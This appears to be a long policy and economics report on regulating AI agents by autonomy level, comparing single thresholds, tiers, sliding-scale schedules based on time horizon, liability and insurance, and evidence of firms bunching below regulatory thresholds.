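At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the research and calls on the agent for summaries or code. At level 2, the user and agent are collaborators who divide up a plan, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3, the agent does most of the work and consults the user about preferences and expert judgements. At level 4, the user is an approver whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, such as using a password. At level 5, the user can only watch the activity log and press an emergency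 off switch.

The table lists the controls that Feng and colleagues consider essential alongside the liability proposal. The two sets of levels match only roughly, because Soder and colleagues' levels also depend on the breadth of an agent's tasks and its access to tools.

| Level | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Controls the agent must offer (Feng and colleagues) | Who is liable (Soder and colleagues) |
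|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User does the planning and starts or approves each action | Mostly the user |
| 2 | Collaborator | Either side can hand over control; both see progress | Mostly the user |
| 3 | Consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback | Unclear |
| 4 | Approver | Requests for approval, on conditions the user can set | More on the developer; strict liability possible |
| 5 | Observer | Emergency off switch | More on the developer; strict liability more plausible |

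The controls get lighter as autonomy rises. A legislator who copied that column would impose the lightest duties on the most autonomous agents, so the heavier duties would have to come from elsewhere. Feng and colleagues suggest that evaluators test the parts responsible for long-term planning more rigorously in agents at levels 4 and 5, and examine how agents at levels 2 and 3 decide when to ask for help. These duties differ in kind, so a sliding scale would have no single amount to increase, which is an argument for tiers.

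The proposed "autonomy certificate" would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as METR or a government institute, with evidence that it behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. Adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment could invalidate the certificate, so the developer would have to renew it, perhaps through a faster procedure if the change was minor. This partly solves the problem that a customer can change an agent's setting overnight, although someone would still have to notice the change.

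Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen pass mark, it is at level 5. If it fails, it tries again with a person or another AI system available to give approvals, as a level 4 user would. The helper does more in each round until the agent passes. If the pass mark were 80%, an agent that scored 55% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% when it could also consult the helper would be at level 3.

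This test replaces a declared level with a measured one, but it measures how much help an agent needs rather than how much its operator will give it. An incompetent agent that passes only when a person does most of the planning would be rated level 1, even if its owner lets it run unattended on company files. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from ability, but their test partly mixes the two.

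In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil rate what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what the company lets it do from A1 to A5. The capability rating limits how high the permission level can be. Reviewers choose a level within that limit by asking how much damage the agent could do, whether anyone could undo its actions and who would be accountable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where a person starts every task, the application needs a redesign.

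An agent's context can matter more than its ability. Zheng and colleagues treat the changes an agent commits to a software archive as reversible, because someone can restore the earlier version, but not the commands an agent sends to an industrial chemical process. They expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

### Tiers that developers already use

The leading AI companies already have tiers for autonomy in their voluntary safety policies, mostly for AI systems that do AI research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a threshold for models that have substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. A higher threshold applies to models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. To protect models from theft, the framework recommends the third of five security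 levels defined by the research organisation RAND at the lower threshold and the fourth at the higher one.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" thresholds. For AI self-improvement, a model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical if it can carry out AI research fully automatically. A High model requires safeguards before release, and a Critical model also requires them during development. The tier therefore affects both when a duty begins and how much it requires.

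In March 2025, Anthropic split the AI-research threshold in its policy in two. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The policy also had a checkpoint below both, at software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, which led only to further testing. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy but kept the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

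That checkpoint is the closest any of these policies came to basing a tier on the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours on METR's tests, would fall in the middle of the checkpoint's range. The other thresholds are descriptions, and the company that wrote them decides whether its model fits them. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether a model can match an entry-level researcher, so a legislator who borrowed these tiers would need an outside test for each.

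Feng and colleagues object instead to how policies like those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind use the ability to complete certain tasks alone as a sign of risk. Suppose a threshold is the ability to earn money independently. One agent does it alone, and another fails only because it stops for a user to click "approve". Under the policy, the second agent would count as safer, though in practice the two carry similar risks. A tier for agents that succeed with one approval would catch the second agent, which a pass-or-fail threshold misses.

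The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires tiers for the most advanced models. Under its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, a company that signs must define tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The company must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier.

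Signatories must also estimate when they expect to have a model that passes the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. These estimates provide some of the warning that autonomy scores lack. At METR's estimated growth rate, a developer whose agent has a 5-hour horizon could tell the regulator to expect an 8-hour agent in about three months.

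Each company writes its own tiers, so one company's second tier may be another's third, and a company that wants to avoid extra safeguards has a reason to set a high threshold for its next tier. A statute with common tiers would take that choice away from companies, but it would have to fix the tiers before anyone knows which ones are useful.

### How many tiers are enough

One can work out how much precision each extra tier adds. Suppose the ideal duty for each agent, given its risk, is a number from 0 to 100, and that agents are spread evenly over that range. A law with n equal bands gives everyone in a band the duty at its midpoint. Each band is 100/n wide, so the error for an agent is somewhere between zero and 50/n in either direction, with every value equally likely. The variance of an evenly spread quantity is its width squared divided by 12, so the typical error (the square root of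 the average squared error) is

100 / (n√12).

On a scale of 0 to 100, the typical gap between the duty a developer owes and the duty it should owe is about 29 with one band, 14 with two, 10 with three and 7 with four. With one band, every developer owes 50. A cliff that jumps from 0 to 100 at the midpoint has two bands, but its typical gap is also 29, so on this measure it fits no better than giving every developer the same duty. A developer just below the line owes nothing when it should owe about 50, and one just above it owes 100.

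Legislators will usually want to exempt the lowest band completely. The exempt developers then all owe too little, so the best first threshold is lower than it would be with equally spaced bands. With m bands above the exempt one, the best first threshold is 100/(2m + 1), and the typical error is that number divided by √3.

| Thresholds | Typical error, equal bands | Typical error, lowest band exempt |
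|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 58 |
| 1 | 14 | 19 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |

The best single threshold with an exemption exempts everything below 33 and sets a duty of 67 above it. If a duty of 100 represents the full $6 million, the typical error with this threshold is about $1.2 million a year. Three thresholds reduce that to about $500,000.

The damage from setting a duty too strict or too lax usually grows faster than the error. When a duty is close to ideal, making it slightly stricter adds almost as much safety as burden, so small errors do little damage. If the damage grows with the square of the error, as is usually assumed, n equal bands leave 1/n² of the damage from one band. Two bands remove 75% of the damage, three 89%, and four 94%.

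The economist Robert Wilson found the same pattern in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing* (1989) for goods such as electricity whose supply can fall short. Ideally, the supplier would rank each customer individually by how much they value the service. If it instead sorts customers into n priority classes, the loss compared with that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n². The result assumes that customers' valuations vary smoothly and that the supplier chooses the classes well.

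R. Preston McAfee's *Coarse Matching* (2002) analyzes pairing between two groups when each pair's output is the product of its members' qualities, so total output is highest when the best work with the best. The groups could be risky agents and skilled auditors. Sorting each group into "high" and "low" classes, then randomly pairing high with high and low with low, captures at least half of the gain from perfect pairing over random pairing. When qualities are evenly spread, it captures three-quarters.

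McAfee's guarantee holds only if both groups satisfy a condition on how their numbers thin out towards the extremes, which excludes groups where a few members are far above the rest. Agents' time horizons may not meet this condition. If most agents on the market have horizons of minutes and a few have horizons of many hours, two classes could miss much of the gain. Measuring horizons in doublings rather than hours would make the spread more even, but this would help only if risk also rises with each doubling.

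The 1/n² rule assumes that damage grows with the square of the error. If damage grows in proportion to the error, the loss falls only as 1/n, and a fourth or fifth band is worth more. If danger jumps at a particular level of ability, a threshold at that level is worth more than any number of evenly spaced ones.

Legislators have to weigh the gain in precision from each extra threshold against the cost of drafting, testing and defending it. Suppose a uniform duty would waste $10 million a year across the industry. Under the 1/n² rule, a second band would save $7.5 million a year, a third $1.4 million more, a fourth $490,000 and a fifth $225,000. Three bands are best if each threshold costs $1 million a year to maintain, and four are best if each costs $400,000. Bank regulators face the same trade-off when they put the largest banks into bands for capital surcharges.

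The scales by Soder et al., Feng et al. and Zheng et al. each have five levels. Zheng et al. chose five to balance meaningful differences with ease of use, and accept that other organisations may prefer another number. Five levels are probably more than necessary for a single duty that varies only in amount. They are easier to justify when each level brings a different kind of duty.

### More borders to dispute

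A badly placed threshold does less damage in a tiered law than in a law with a single threshold. Critics can object that a legislator who can't justify one threshold won't be able to justify three, and the thresholds at 2, 4 and 8 hours would in practice be guesses, because nobody has measured how much harm incident reports prevent per hour of time horizon. But setting a single threshold an hour too high exempts every agent in that hour from all $6 million of duties, while setting one of three $2 million steps an hour too high exempts those agents from a third of the duties.

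The objection that tiers would cause more disputes is harder to dismiss. If scores are spread evenly, three thresholds leave three times as many developers close enough to a border to contest their result, though each has a third as much to gain. If a developer has an even chance of winning a challenge, avoiding a $6 million duty at a single threshold is worth $3 million on average, and avoiding a $2 million duty at one of three tiers is worth $1 million. If a challenge costs $1.5 million in repeat tests and lawyers, developers will contest the single threshold but accept the tiers. If it costs $200,000, they will contest both, and the tiered law will produce three times as many disputes. Since METR can evaluate a model in a week or two, challenges may well be cheap, and legislators would need rules that limit retests. Noise in the scores adds to the problem because it puts more developers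 in the wrong tier, though usually by only one.

Courts could also drop levels altogether when deciding liability. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes sorting cases by the kind of interaction that led to the harm: "autonomous drift", pure tool use, or planning together with the user. Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings would cover pure tool use, and joint planning would fall under a test like the one courts use to decide how much control a client has over an independent contractor. The same agent could be both a tool and a planning partner on the same day, so a level fixed at the time of sale could lead a court to hold the wrong party liable. That is a good reason for courts to look at the facts of each case, but this approach is less useful for audits and safety plans, which developers need to prepare before any harm has occurred.

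Tiers also work badly when an ordinary person has to act on the category at once. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales wrote the report behind the British rules on self-driving cars. People who responded to their consultation wanted a "clear bright line" between systems that require the driver's attention and those that don't. A driver needs to know whether it is safe to look away, and five levels would make that harder to remember. A company with a legal department can cope with four bands of audit duties, but someone supervising an AI agent at work may need an answer as simple as the driver's.

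## The case for duties that rise continuously

Adding tiers makes each step up in duties smaller, and a sliding scale removes the steps. Its supporters argue that duties should rise gradually because risk usually does. The fullest version of this argument comes from criminal law, where the legal scholar Adam Kolber objects that tiny differences in conduct can lead to huge differences in punishment.

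### Smooth and bumpy laws

Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, calls a legal relationship "smooth" if a gradual change in the input causes a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch. It is "bumpy" if a gradual change sometimes has no effect and sometimes a dramatic one, as with an ordinary light switch. A flat $100 speeding fine is bumpy because a driver 1 mph over the limit pays as much as one 40 mph over. A fine of $10 for each mph over the limit is much smoother.

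In Virginia, a person who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school faces at least a year in prison under an offence that doesn't apply at 1,001 feet. Kolber argues that legislators don't have to attach the whole penalty to one line, even if the law has to draw a line somewhere, as defenders of such rules usually say. They could add a day in prison for each foot inside the zone, so a dealer at the school gate would get nearly three extra years and a dealer at 999 feet would get one extra day.

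Some of his other proposals are more modest. Legislators could create intermediate offences, which would add tiers. Judges could give shorter sentences to defendants who narrowly fail to prove a defence. They could also give some credit for home confinement before trial, for which many American courts now give none.

Kolber (2021) argues in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that people often choose legal lines without the information they need to place them well. American jurors may have to decide whether a reckless killing was murder or manslaughter without knowing the sentence for either. He compares this to having to say where "tall" begins in a line of 100 women ordered by height, without knowing whether they need to reach a shelf or play professional basketball. A slightly misplaced line can produce a very wrong outcome under a bumpy law, where consequences jump at the line, but a similar error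 under a smooth law, where consequences change gradually, makes the outcome only slightly wrong.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of an autonomy law, legislators set the 8-hour threshold an hour too high, at 9 hours. The developer of an 8.5-hour agent then avoids $6 million of duties. If legislators instead set the sliding scale an hour too high, so that it runs from 5 to 11 hours rather than 4 to 10, no developer underpays by more than $1 million.

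But the mistake affects many more developers under the sliding scale. If agents' scores are spread evenly, the total underpayment is the same, because it is $6 million per agent over one hour of scores under the cliff and up to $1 million per agent over seven hours under the scale. Smoothing therefore helps only if one large error does more damage than several small ones. If damage grows with the square of the error, as in the argument for tiers, the mistake does about a sixth as much damage under the sliding scale as under the cliff.

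Legislators and courts have smoothed the law before. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, accident victims who were even slightly at fault could lose all their compensation. Most American states now use some form of comparative negligence, which reduces the victim's compensation in proportion to their share of the blame. Kolber still doesn't think smooth laws are always better. He accepts that the simple distinction between serious and minor crimes probably works best for police officers deciding whether they need an arrest warrant.

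### Objections from criminal law

Kolber lists four drawbacks of smoothing. It is usually easier to decide whether someone crossed a line than to work out how far past it they went. Some jumps cannot be removed, since the first night in prison is much worse than the thousandth. Fixed penalties may give people clearer warning, and they limit a judge's discretion and so the room for bias.

The last two costs largely disappear if the law uses a formula, because a developer can work out its duties from its score and officials have no discretion. The cost of finding the facts matters more. Under a single threshold, a company with a 40-hour agent can admit that it is over the threshold and skip the test. Under a sliding scale, it needs an exact score unless it is already past the point where the duty stops rising. The first-night problem also applies to safety duties, since an auditor needs a contract,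 security clearances and access to the model before starting work.

Eisenberg (2021), in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, accepts that smooth punishment is preferable and examines why it is hard to achieve. Fines and sentence lengths can easily be adjusted by tiny amounts, but a person is either in prison or not, and that difference remains however many intermediate punishments legislators invent. The same distinction applies to safety duties, since an official can ask for 10% more testing but must either grant a licence or refuse it.

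Policymakers can sometimes set an exchange rate between different kinds of burden. Eisenberg describes a Rhode Island programme that lets eligible offenders swap each day in prison for two days of electronically monitored home confinement. Everyone eligible has taken the swap since the programme began in 1989, so, at least for them, two days at home are clearly a lighter punishment than one in prison. A regulator who let developers swap audit hours for human review of an agent's actions could also set the rate wrong, and every developer would then choose the lighter duty.

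Eisenberg also points out that stigma tends to be all-or-nothing. Someone convicted of drug possession and someone convicted of violent assault may face the same restrictions on jobs and housing, because both crimes are felonies. An official label such as "high autonomy" could affect developers in a similar way if corporate customers refused to buy any agent that carried it. A sliding scale without named levels would largely avoid this.

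Her other objection is that the input can be disputed. Judges often have to decide whether a person acted reasonably, and the answer depends on whose point of view they adopt. A test score is less open to dispute, but someone still has to choose the tasks and the people whose working time defines each task's length. Kolber likewise says that choosing the right input comes before making the law smooth. If a time horizon is a poor guide to danger, a smooth formula based on it will produce precise but wrong duties.

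Segev (2021), in *Continuity in Morality and Law*, challenges the preference for smooth laws. He reconstructs the argument for them as saying that the law should often be continuous because morality is usually continuous and the law should usually track morality. He accepts the first premise, though only on the minority view that right and wrong are matters of degree. He doubts the second because the reasons for and against smoothing are of the same kind. A sentence that closely matches an offender's guilt prevents undeserved suffering, but so does a simple speed limit that drivers understand and police can enforce. If the simple rule prevents more suffering, he argues, it is misleading to call its imprecision an "error". He thinks the law is just as likely to be too continuous as not continuous enough.

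That objection also applies to safety duties, because it depends on facts about which rules work, and nobody has those facts for AI. The moral argument against over-punishment mostly doesn't apply. Many people think it is wrong to knowingly imprison someone for longer than they deserve, even if this saves money, but few would object as strongly to a company paying for slightly too much testing. The case for a sliding scale in AI therefore has to rest on its practical benefits, mainly a closer match between duty and risk and a weaker incentive to stay just below a threshold.

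### Two schedules

A schedule is a formula that converts a score into an amount of duty. Let h be the agent's time horizon in hours. The developer owes a floor amount L at any score up to a, and a cap amount U at any score from z upwards. Between a and z, a linear schedule is

D = L + (U − L) × (h − a) / (z − a)

and a logarithmic schedule is

D = L + (U − L) × log(h/a) / log(z/a).

The linear schedule adds the same amount for each extra hour of horizon, and the logarithmic schedule adds the same amount each time the horizon doubles. Suppose the duty is outside testing, rising from a floor of 100 hours of testers' work at a 1-hour horizon to a cap of 900 hours at a 16-hour horizon. The horizon doubles four times over that range, so the logarithmic schedule adds 200 hours of testing per doubling. The linear schedule adds about 53 hours of testing for each extra hour of horizon.

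| Time horizon | Testing owed, linear | Testing owed, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 2 hours | 153 hours | 300 hours |
| 4 hours | 260 hours | 500 hours |
| 8 hours | 473 hours | 700 hours |
| 16 hours | 900 hours | 900 hours |
| 32 hours | 900 hours | 900 hours |

A logarithmic schedule suits a quantity that doubles at regular intervals. If the horizon of leading agents is h now and doubles every T days, after t days it is h × 2^(t/T). Its base-2 logarithm is log₂(h) + t/T, which rises by the same amount each day. At METR's estimate of 131 days per doubling, a leading developer's testing duty would grow by about 1.5 hours a day. The company could budget for that, and testing firms could hire at a steady pace. Under the linear schedule, the four successive doublings would add 53, 107, 213 and 427 hours.

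The difference grows much larger if legislators leave out the cap. At the same growth rate, a leading agent would have a horizon of more than 5,000 hours three years after reaching 16 hours. For that one agent, its developer would have to do about 2,600 hours of testing under the logarithmic schedule and about 280,000 under the linear one, which is roughly a year's work for 150 people.

A logarithmic schedule also suits METR's curve, on which each doubling is already an equal step. Under this schedule, a score that is 10% too high adds 28 hours of testing anywhere between the floor and the cap.

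However, the logarithm is a good measure of risk only if each doubling adds about the same amount of danger. The earlier fixed-cost argument assumed that harm grows in proportion to the horizon. If so, a 16-hour agent is twice as dangerous as an 8-hour one, but its developer owes only 29% more testing under the logarithmic schedule. Without a cap, the duty would fall further behind the risk with each doubling. Fithian's finding that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems also gives reason to doubt that all doublings matter equally, though it concerns weaker agents than these. The best argument for the logarithm is that it keeps the duty feasible, and legislators who think risk rises faster would have to add other measures for the strongest agents.

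A logarithmic schedule also puts a heavier burden on developers of weak agents. Just above 1 hour, a developer owes about 290 more hours of testing for each extra hour of horizon, compared with 53 under the linear schedule. At 16 hours, the logarithmic schedule adds only 18. The testing requirement therefore starts rising much more steeply at the floor, which would give small companies more reason to stay there.

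Each schedule also depends on its cap. In this example, the strongest agents may already have reached it, since an early version of Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours. Their developers would then all owe the maximum, and the formula would distinguish only among weaker agents. Raising the cap would require a test that is reliable above 16 hours.

### Which duties can scale

A duty can rise with the autonomy score if it can be set at different amounts and a larger amount does more good. Examples include hours of testing, how long a company keeps its agent's logs, the size of its insurance policy, the fee it pays to the regulator and the share of the agent's actions that a person reviews. Bank regulators similarly require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans.

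Registration and licensing mostly can't scale with autonomy scores, so they need thresholds. Incident reporting mostly needs one too, though the law could shorten the reporting deadline or lower the level of harm that counts as an incident as scores rise.

The table applies both schedules to an agent with a 6-hour horizon. The law covers only developers above a training-compute threshold, all of whom must register. Developers must report incidents once an agent's horizon reaches 2 hours, as in the tiered example, and need a licence once it reaches 8 hours. All the amounts are invented.

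| Duty | Up to 1 hour | From 16 hours | 6-hour agent, linear | 6-hour agent, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 100 hours | 900 hours | 367 hours | 617 hours |
| Log retention | 6 months | 36 months | 16 months | 25 months |
| Insurance cover | $10 million | $250 million | $90 million | $165 million |
| Yearly fee | $20,000 | $500,000 | $180,000 | $330,000 |
| Share of important actions reviewed | 2% | 50% | 18% | 33% |
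| Registration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | No | Yes | No | No |

A 6-hour agent is a third of the way from 1 to 16 hours when measured in hours, but almost two-thirds of the way when measured in doublings. Using doublings instead of hours would therefore nearly double most of the duties for this agent, which could matter more to its developer than whether the law uses tiers or a sliding scale.

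Reviewing the agent's actions could be the most expensive duty in the table. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 important actions a day, such as sending payments or changing customer records, and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. Reviewing 18% of them takes 12 working hours a day, and reviewing 33% takes 22. The customer pays for this review, and the cost grows with use, whereas the developer pays for testing once per version. A tired reviewer can also meet the duty on paper by clicking "approve" without reading.

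The floor also creates a jump. In this example, a company that crosses the compute threshold goes from no duties to 100 hours of testing, a $10 million insurance policy and registration. Legislators could remove most of this jump by setting the floor at zero, but they would then require one-hour audits and tiny insurance policies that cost more to arrange than they are worth.

### Article 14(3) of the AI Act

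The EU's AI Act already contains a duty that rises with autonomy, although it doesn't tie that duty to a numerical measure. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 14(3) requires this oversight to be in proportion to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the company using it to carry out, or both.

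Kolber separates whether a law is smooth from whether it is a rule, such as a 60 mph limit, or a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unsafe speed. In his terms, Article 14(3) is a smooth standard, and the schedules above are smooth rules. Segev replies that choosing between rules and standards involves the same trade-off between accuracy and simplicity as choosing between smooth and bumpy laws.

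A standard can account for facts that a time horizon misses. A hiring agent with a 1-hour horizon can harm people more than a 10-hour agent that tidies a company's old files, so the first may need closer oversight under Article 14(3). A formula based only on time horizon would instead require closer oversight of the second.

The drawback is that providers can't calculate how much oversight the law requires. Suppose a company's agent rejects 1,000 job applicants a day and a recruiter needs three minutes to check each rejection. Checking 5% of them would take 2.5 hours a day, and checking 50% would take 25. Article 14(3) could support either percentage, and authorities in two countries might disagree. If the company thinks the required share is equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 50%, its best guess is about 28%, but it would have to check about 46% to be 90% sure of complying.

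Enforcement also makes the standard less smooth. An authority that thinks 30% was necessary will find that a company checking 25% has broken the law. It can adjust the fine to the seriousness of the breach, but the finding itself is yes or no. For the company, the duty can therefore work like a single threshold set at an unknown level. Article 14 does give a number for one use, identifying people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. In most such cases, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

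*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a review of more than 40 regulatory documents, describes a "human oversight paradox", in which legal requirements for human control conflict with the autonomous nature of AI systems. The conflict arises when autonomy means how much control the user keeps. If a company has a person approve each decision because its agent's autonomy level is high, the level falls, and so does the amount of oversight required. A score from testing the agent's ability avoids this circularity because that ability stays the same however many actions a person approves.

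The Commission could recover some predictability by publishing a default schedule and letting a provider show that its system needs less oversight, or an authority show that it needs more. This would work like the presumption at 10^25 FLOP, where the compute threshold settles most cases and the underlying standard applies to the rest.

### Charging for risk

Governments can also make developers pay for the risk they create and let them decide how to reduce it. The payment rises with the risk, so no one has to write a schedule for testing hours or log retention. Liability, insurance and fees all work this way to some extent.

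Under strict liability, a developer whose agent causes 20 incidents a year at $500,000 each pays $10 million. A safeguard that costs $1.5 million and prevents four of those incidents saves the developer $2 million in liability, so it is worth buying. A duty based on the agent's time horizon doesn't give the developer this incentive, because the safeguard doesn't change the time horizon score.

Negligence is much less smooth. Fennell (2024), in *Lumps and Lapses in Tort Law*, compares the way courts decide liability to converting a greyscale photograph to black and white, because they reduce complicated facts to an on/off judgement. They do so only after an accident, which means many small acts of carelessness never lead to liability. Kolber similarly complains that a slightly careless person may owe millions, while one who was just careful enough may owe nothing. A law that relies on negligence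 therefore brings back the cliff, and a court decides where it is only afterwards.

Strict liability also works badly for very large disasters, since a company worth $1 billion can't pay for $50 billion of damage. In 2024 Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable, and adding punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the risk of disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose that for every 100 ordinary incidents there is a 1% chance of such a disaster, with $50 billion of damage. The expected loss is $500 million, so a court would add $5 million to the damages for each ordinary incident. But the court would have to estimate the 1%, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

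Weil also supports compulsory liability insurance. With insurance, a developer pays for risk every year through its premium, instead of only after an accident, and the insurer has a reason to check the developer's safeguards. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Its draft made the degree of autonomy one of the factors in whether a system was high-risk, and therefore in whether its operator needed insurance. But it set the same limits on compensation for every system, at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and certain other losses. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of its own liability proposal in 2022.

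Insurance premiums track risk only if insurers can tell a safe agent from a dangerous one. Insurers normally learn this from past claims, but there are few of those when the leading agents change every few months. An insurer that can't tell the agents apart will charge similar premiums for both, so a developer will save little by being careful.

A fee is simpler. With the logarithmic schedule in the table, a developer would pay an extra $120,000 a year for each doubling of its agent's horizon, and the regulator could spend the money on tests. But the fee would depend only on ability, so the developers of two agents with the same score would pay the same amount even if only one agent had good safeguards. The regulator could offer a discount for safeguards that an auditor has checked, although the discount would need its own schedule.

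*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewarding developers that do more than the law requires. The regulator sets a minimum level of compliance, and developers decide how much to spend on safety before submitting their models. The regulator bars models below the minimum and randomly pairs the rest. The more compliant model in each pair wins a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval, and the loser can still release its model. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers don't get back what they spent.

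The auction keeps a cliff at the minimum but adds a smooth incentive above it. Suppose the premium is worth $2 million to a developer whose rivals' spending is spread evenly between $1 million and $3 million. Each extra $100,000 it spends raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, which is worth $100,000. The extra safety spending breaks even throughout that range, whereas under a simple minimum the developer would stop at $1 million.

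In experiments, the auction raised compliance by about 20% and participation by 15% compared with a simple minimum standard. The model assumes that a single number can describe compliance, that greater compliance always costs more, and that the developer and the regulator test on the same kind of data. The last assumption matters most for autonomy, because a developer that chose easier test data could win the premium without a safer agent. The proposal doesn't use autonomy as a measure. A regulator could adapt it by setting a higher minimum for agents with longer time horizons, but would then have to decide whether that minimum should rise in steps or continuously.

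## How firms respond to thresholds in tax and regulation

The main objection to a cliff assumes that developers will gather just below it. If hardly any did so to avoid a sudden $6 million jump in costs, legislators would have much less reason to use tiers or formulas. Economists have tested this assumption on income taxes, cars, labour law and school exams by counting cases on either side of a threshold. They usually find bunching where the jump is large, but the share of people who react varies widely, and some change what they do while others change only what they report.

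### The bunching method

A cluster of firms below a threshold is weak evidence that they are responding to it, because they might have been there anyway. Researchers cannot observe the distribution that would exist without the threshold, so they have to estimate it. Suzuki's *Bunching Estimation and Its Theoretical and Empirical Progress* describes the usual method. Researchers sort incomes, weights or scores into narrow bins and count the cases in each. They then leave out the bins near the threshold, fit a smooth curve through the rest and extend it across the gap.

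The excess is the number of cases just below the threshold minus the number that the curve predicts there. At a notch there should also be a gap above the threshold, equal in size to the excess, because the cases missing from above are the extra ones below. Researchers therefore widen the ignored range until the excess and the gap match (Alosa 2025, *Bunching Techniques to Identify Threshold Effects*, lecture slides).

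The excess also shows how far people moved. If B is the excess and h is the number of cases that the curve predicts per unit at the threshold, then

largest move ≈ B / h.

In the invented example from the start, there are 12 more agents below 8 hours than the curve predicts, and 12 fewer above. The curve predicts 10 agents per half-hour band, or 20 per hour of time horizon, so the largest move is 12/20 = 0.6 hours. The most capable agent that moved below the line would have scored about 8.6 hours without the threshold.

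One AI agent's measured autonomy stayed between 8 and 8.5 hours, although its developer could probably have saved money by moving it out of that range. Such cases show how many people don't respond to a threshold. Suppose a country taxes all of a person's income at 10% if they earn up to 500,000 rupees and at 15% if they earn more. Someone who earns 500,000 keeps 450,000, but someone who earns 520,000 keeps only 442,000. Anyone who earns between 500,000 and about 529,000 could work less and keep more money. If everyone noticed the rule and could adjust freely, nobody would earn an amount in that range.

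Researchers can correct their estimate by counting the people who stay just above a threshold despite having reason to move below it. If one developer in ten doesn't respond, the 12 agents that moved are 90% of those whose developers had reason to move them. The full number is then 12/0.9, or about 13.3, and the largest move is about 0.67 hours.

Economists usually also want the elasticity, the percentage change in behaviour for each 1% change in the incentive, to predict the effect of a different tax. Suppose a marginal tax rate rises from 20% to 30% at an income of $50,000. Workers then keep 70 cents of each extra dollar above that income instead of 80, which is 12.5% less. If the largest reduction in income is from $51,250 to $50,000, or 2.5% of the threshold, the elasticity is 2.5/12.5 = 0.2.

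This last step is the most disputed. Drawing on *Bunching* (2016), a review of the method by the economist Henrik Kleven, Alosa explains that a pile below a threshold is good evidence that people responded, but that the elasticity also depends on tax evasion, uncertainty about income, fixed working hours, the cost of adjusting, inattention, and a preference for round numbers. A small pile could mean that people care little about the tax, or that they care a lot but can't easily adjust.

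Blomquist, Newey and colleagues show in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that if people's underlying differences can take any form, the amount of bunching gives no information about the size of the elasticity. Estimates of the amount of bunching can also be wrong. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, found that the standard method overstated bunching among charities, partly because it ignores how a charity's size in one year affects its size in the next.

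A legislator choosing between designs may only need to know that firms respond to large notches. Predicting how many firms would still respond if the jump were $3 million instead of $6 million requires the disputed step.

### Smaller firms and heavier cars

French labour law adds many duties when a firm reaches 50 employees, such as setting up a works council and following a more expensive procedure for mass layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a cluster of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. They fitted a model in which better managers run larger firms, and used the cluster and the drop to estimate that the duties were equivalent to a tax of about 2.3% on labour.

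"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution: Evidence from France" estimates that labor rules that start at 50 employees cost the French economy 3.4% of GDP if wages are slow to fall, and 1.3% if wages adjust freely. Most of the difference comes from unemployment, which the bunching of firms just below 50 doesn't measure. Firms that stay at 49 therefore account for only part of the loss, and larger firms that comply add to it. The headcounts came from firms' own tax filings, so some firms may have employed 52 people and reported 49.

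Carmakers in Japan responded to thresholds in fuel-economy rules by adding weight to their cars, which made the cars worse. The rules set a target for each car according to its weight, and the target falls in steps as weight rises. For example, if a 1,300 kg car must travel 17 km on a litre of fuel and a 1,320 kg car only 16 km, a maker struggling to meet the first target can add 20 kg to qualify for the second.

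Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used data on every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year. They found that vehicles clustered clearly at the weights where the fuel-economy target drops. They estimate that makers increased the weight of 10% of vehicles in response to the policy, by 110 kg on average. Most weight steps under the newer rules are only slightly wider, at 120 kg.

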